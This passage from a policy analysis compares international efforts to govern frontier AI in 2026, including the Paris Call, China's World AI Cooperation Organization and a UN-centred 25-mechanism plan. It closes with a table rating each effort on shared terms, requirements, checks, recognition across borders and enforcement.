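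OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later described Altman's forum as one for "the different democratic countries", although it sounds the most open of the three. He said that the United States would lead it and that creating standards would help ensure continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*.

Lehane's remark matters because most AI standards have no consequences for those who ignore them. A country that had to adopt common testing rules to keep its access to the best American models would have a strong reason to do so. But five days before the lunch, the US government had cut off Anthropic's Fable model without having published a threshold for doing so. A country could follow every agreed standard and still lose access because Washington was worried about something else.

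Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, advised the G7 to accept the companies' offer with changes. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argued that companies want one set of rules because differing national rules would break up their market. He added that purely technical standards would suit them and let governments appear to be acting. Wheeler wanted governments and civil society to take part, and the standards to also cover how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give other developers fair access to computing power. He called a voluntary standard "only a suggestion" and said the results should be enforceable.

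One of his models is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk a place on its blacklist, and foreign banks then become wary of doing business there. (His other model is the Basel Committee, though he misdates its founding to the years after the 2008 financial crisis.)

A blacklist for AI would put pressure on countries that buy models from abroad, but much less on the United States and China, which build their own. Yet the standards most need to bind developers in those two countries. Wheeler is right to demand enforcement, but enforcement against developers would have to come from the governments that regulate them or from the markets where they sell.

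Several separate initiatives followed the Évian meeting. A week later the United States and its partners signed the AI Opportunity Statement, and in September six American companies signed the White House Accord. In November France cited the Évian meeting as groundwork for a new declaration, which the United States did not sign.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron presented that declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards and test methods would support the framework and should keep pace with the models (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

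*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries signed on the day: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already signed the Finnish-Norwegian call. Ten companies also signed the Paris text: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. They promised shutdown mechanisms, alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate".

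The declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacks teeth. The words "where appropriate" leave developers room to skip outside testing. For example, a developer planning six weeks of outside testing could learn that a rival will release a similar model on Friday, decide that the testing is no longer appropriate, and release its own model on Thursday without clearly breaking its promise. The framework is also supposed to build on existing ones, which for frontier models include the companies' own safety frameworks. The signatories could therefore end up collecting different thresholds in one document without choosing among them.

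The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies in September's White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. Support has grown since, and by the Bridgetown summit Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Signing commits a government to no particular law or date, so this growth is stronger evidence of goodwill than of future policy changes.

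Macron went further at Bridgetown, arguing that agreeing to the Call's principles should be a condition of market access. This would put pressure on the companies that build AI, whereas a blacklist would target the countries that buy it. Google and Meta earn a great deal in Europe and would find it hard to stay out. As the text stands, however, the condition would require little more than a signature. It would become useful if the signatories first agreed on what a developer must test and what result is unacceptable, and then wrote the condition into law.

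After the Paris meeting, Britain said it wanted to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 is a wider group that includes both the United States and China. It has endorsed AI principles before, but it has no staff to test a model and no power over its members.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has chosen to build a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies later that year. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in the city.

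Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to deepen their cooperation on innovation. An action plan that China's economic planning agency released at the same conference gives some idea of the priorities. It covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and "security governance", so safety is one subject among several. The agency also published examples of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries. A government whose main problem is a lack of computers and engineers may find this offer more attractive than another declaration about frontier risk.

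The organisation could eventually write common terms or test methods, but its published aims do not commit it to limits on dangerous capabilities. The Chinese initiative closest to shared checks is separate from this organisation. In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating large models.

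The main opposition comes from Washington, which in August drafted the letter telling its partners that they could not join both groups. That objection is about loyalty and would apply however good the organisation's technical work was. A more practical worry is that the host government also regulates and promotes many of the companies whose models the organisation might examine. Hassabis's US-led body would have the same weakness. A test report from either body would be more convincing if testers from the other side had taken part.

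Tanner and colleagues see the organisation as an attempt to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. This is in tension with China's support for the UN. The UN could agree on rules and the new organisation could help poorer countries apply them, but nothing so far obliges them to divide the work this way.

### A plan built around the UN

The most complete design comes from researchers working with the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet conference. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) proposes 25 mechanisms. Although it appeared on an academic preprint server only a year later, the report dates from November 2025 and so does not cover the 2026 plans described above.

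One of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge. The contributors include other Western academics and staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference itself. The report blames much of the fragmentation on export controls and on rules made by "small cliques", without naming the United States.

At the centre of the plan is a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, built on the UN's existing digital office. It would coordinate UN agencies, set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". International conventions would gradually add duties for member states. Around this platform, the researchers would build several more specific arrangements:

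- a network that tracks new capabilities and publishes regular joint tests of frontier models
- a common scale for classifying AI risks, similar to the one that nuclear authorities use for accidents
- mutual recognition of test results and certificates, starting with major economies and high-risk uses
- reviews of whether countries keep their commitments, with damage to a country's reputation if it does not
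- procedures for settling disputes and for acting together in an emergency

This is the only plan in the group that addresses all five conditions, and its approach to mutual recognition is sensible. A few large economies could start by accepting each other's tests in an area where regulators already have experience, such as medical AI, and extend the arrangement as they gained confidence in each other's laboratories.

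The plan is weakest where it needs the most power over governments. In an emergency, countries would coordinate to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. The researchers base this on the emergency committee of the World Health Organization, but that committee only advises the organization's head, whose resulting recommendations do not bind governments. For settling disputes, they use the example of the World Trade Organization, whose Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. A similar body for AI would depend just as much on the consent of the countries it might have to rule against.

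The researchers would also give countries different duties according to their level of development, as climate agreements do. This is fair for duties to pay for training or computing power, but it is a poor basis for safety limits, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is as dangerous in a poor country as in a rich one. Their plan also asks for freer flows of computing power, data and algorithms, and for international agreement on how to manage chips. The United States would have to relax its export controls to meet these requests, so it would probably reject the plan before discussing the parts on testing.

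### The efforts against the five conditions

The table below rates each effort by its stated aims. "Could" means that the condition falls within those aims, even if nobody has started the work.

| Effort | Shared terms | Shared requirements | Shared checks | Recognition across borders | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Compact and Dialogue | Could | No | No | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Could help | No | Supplies evidence only | No | No |
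| Guterres's risk framework | Could | Could, as voluntary baselines | Could | Not stated | No |
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Could | Could | Could, through a new institution | Not stated | No; the institution would convene states |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, with the OECD definition | General duties, no limits | Left to each party | No | By each state that ratifies, once in force |
| Altman's forum and Hassabis's standards body | Could | Could, mainly for testing | Could | Not stated | Possibly, through access to American models |
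| Amodei's coalition | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Possibly, through access to models and chips |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Could | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Paris Call | Could | Could, but with no limits so far | Promised "where appropriate" | Not stated | Only if governments make it a condition of market access |
| Zeng and colleagues' plan | Could | Could | Could | Could | Could, if states agree to conventions |
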